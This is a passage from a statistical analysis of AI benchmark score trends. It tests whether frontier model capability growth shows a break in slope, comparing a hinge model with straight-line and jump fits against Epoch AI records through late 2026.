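| Influential points | The rise is 6.3 to 8.3 without any one model, but 13.6 without the four early ones |
| False breaks | 2.5% of straight-line series would fit a hinge this well |
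| Missed breaks | BIC would miss a real rise of 7.1 in April 2024 22% of the time |
| What would change the conclusion | A frontier score in June 2026 near 163, where the hinge leads, or near 157, where the straight line leads |

A reader with different priors can use the Bayes factor to work out their own answer. The full sensitivity table should appear next to the template. Stacking weights should not be listed with the probabilities, because they measure something else. Walk-forward refits are worth adding whenever the analyst has the scores as they stood at each release.

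The last entry in the template can already be checked. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 contain five records set after Gemini 3 Pro, the latest by Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. Extending the hinge from December 2025 to that date gives 162.9, while the straight line gives 156.9 and the level jump 156.6 (own calculation). The new scores come from a later version of the index, but the two versions differ by at most 1.2 points for the eight frontier models from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro.

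The hinge passed this test. Adding all five records to the 17 points raises the Bayes factor from 3.4 to about 54, and the probability of a break to 92%, or 73% for the sceptic. This exaggerates the evidence because it treats five records set within six months as independent. Adding only Claude Fable 5 gives a Bayes factor of about 8 and a probability of 64%, or 29% for the sceptic (own calculation). The right answer probably lies between these two results, and both make a break clearly more likely than it seemed in November 2025.

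The new records also count against a level jump with no change of slope. Under BIC, the evidence for the hinge over the jump grows from a factor of 1.6 to about 60, again assuming the five new records are independent. They don't rule out smooth acceleration, since the quadratic curve predicted 163.3 for June 2026 (own calculation).

This analysis can't determine whether growth since 2024 is faster than growth before the 2023 pause. Testing AI models released before the pause on more benchmarks would help answer this more than waiting for new releases.

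Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and gives a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a record set on 1 January 2027. A record above that range would suggest that growth had sped up again. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 was already at the top of that month's range of 164 to 174, so the next two or three frontier models will help show whether it has.
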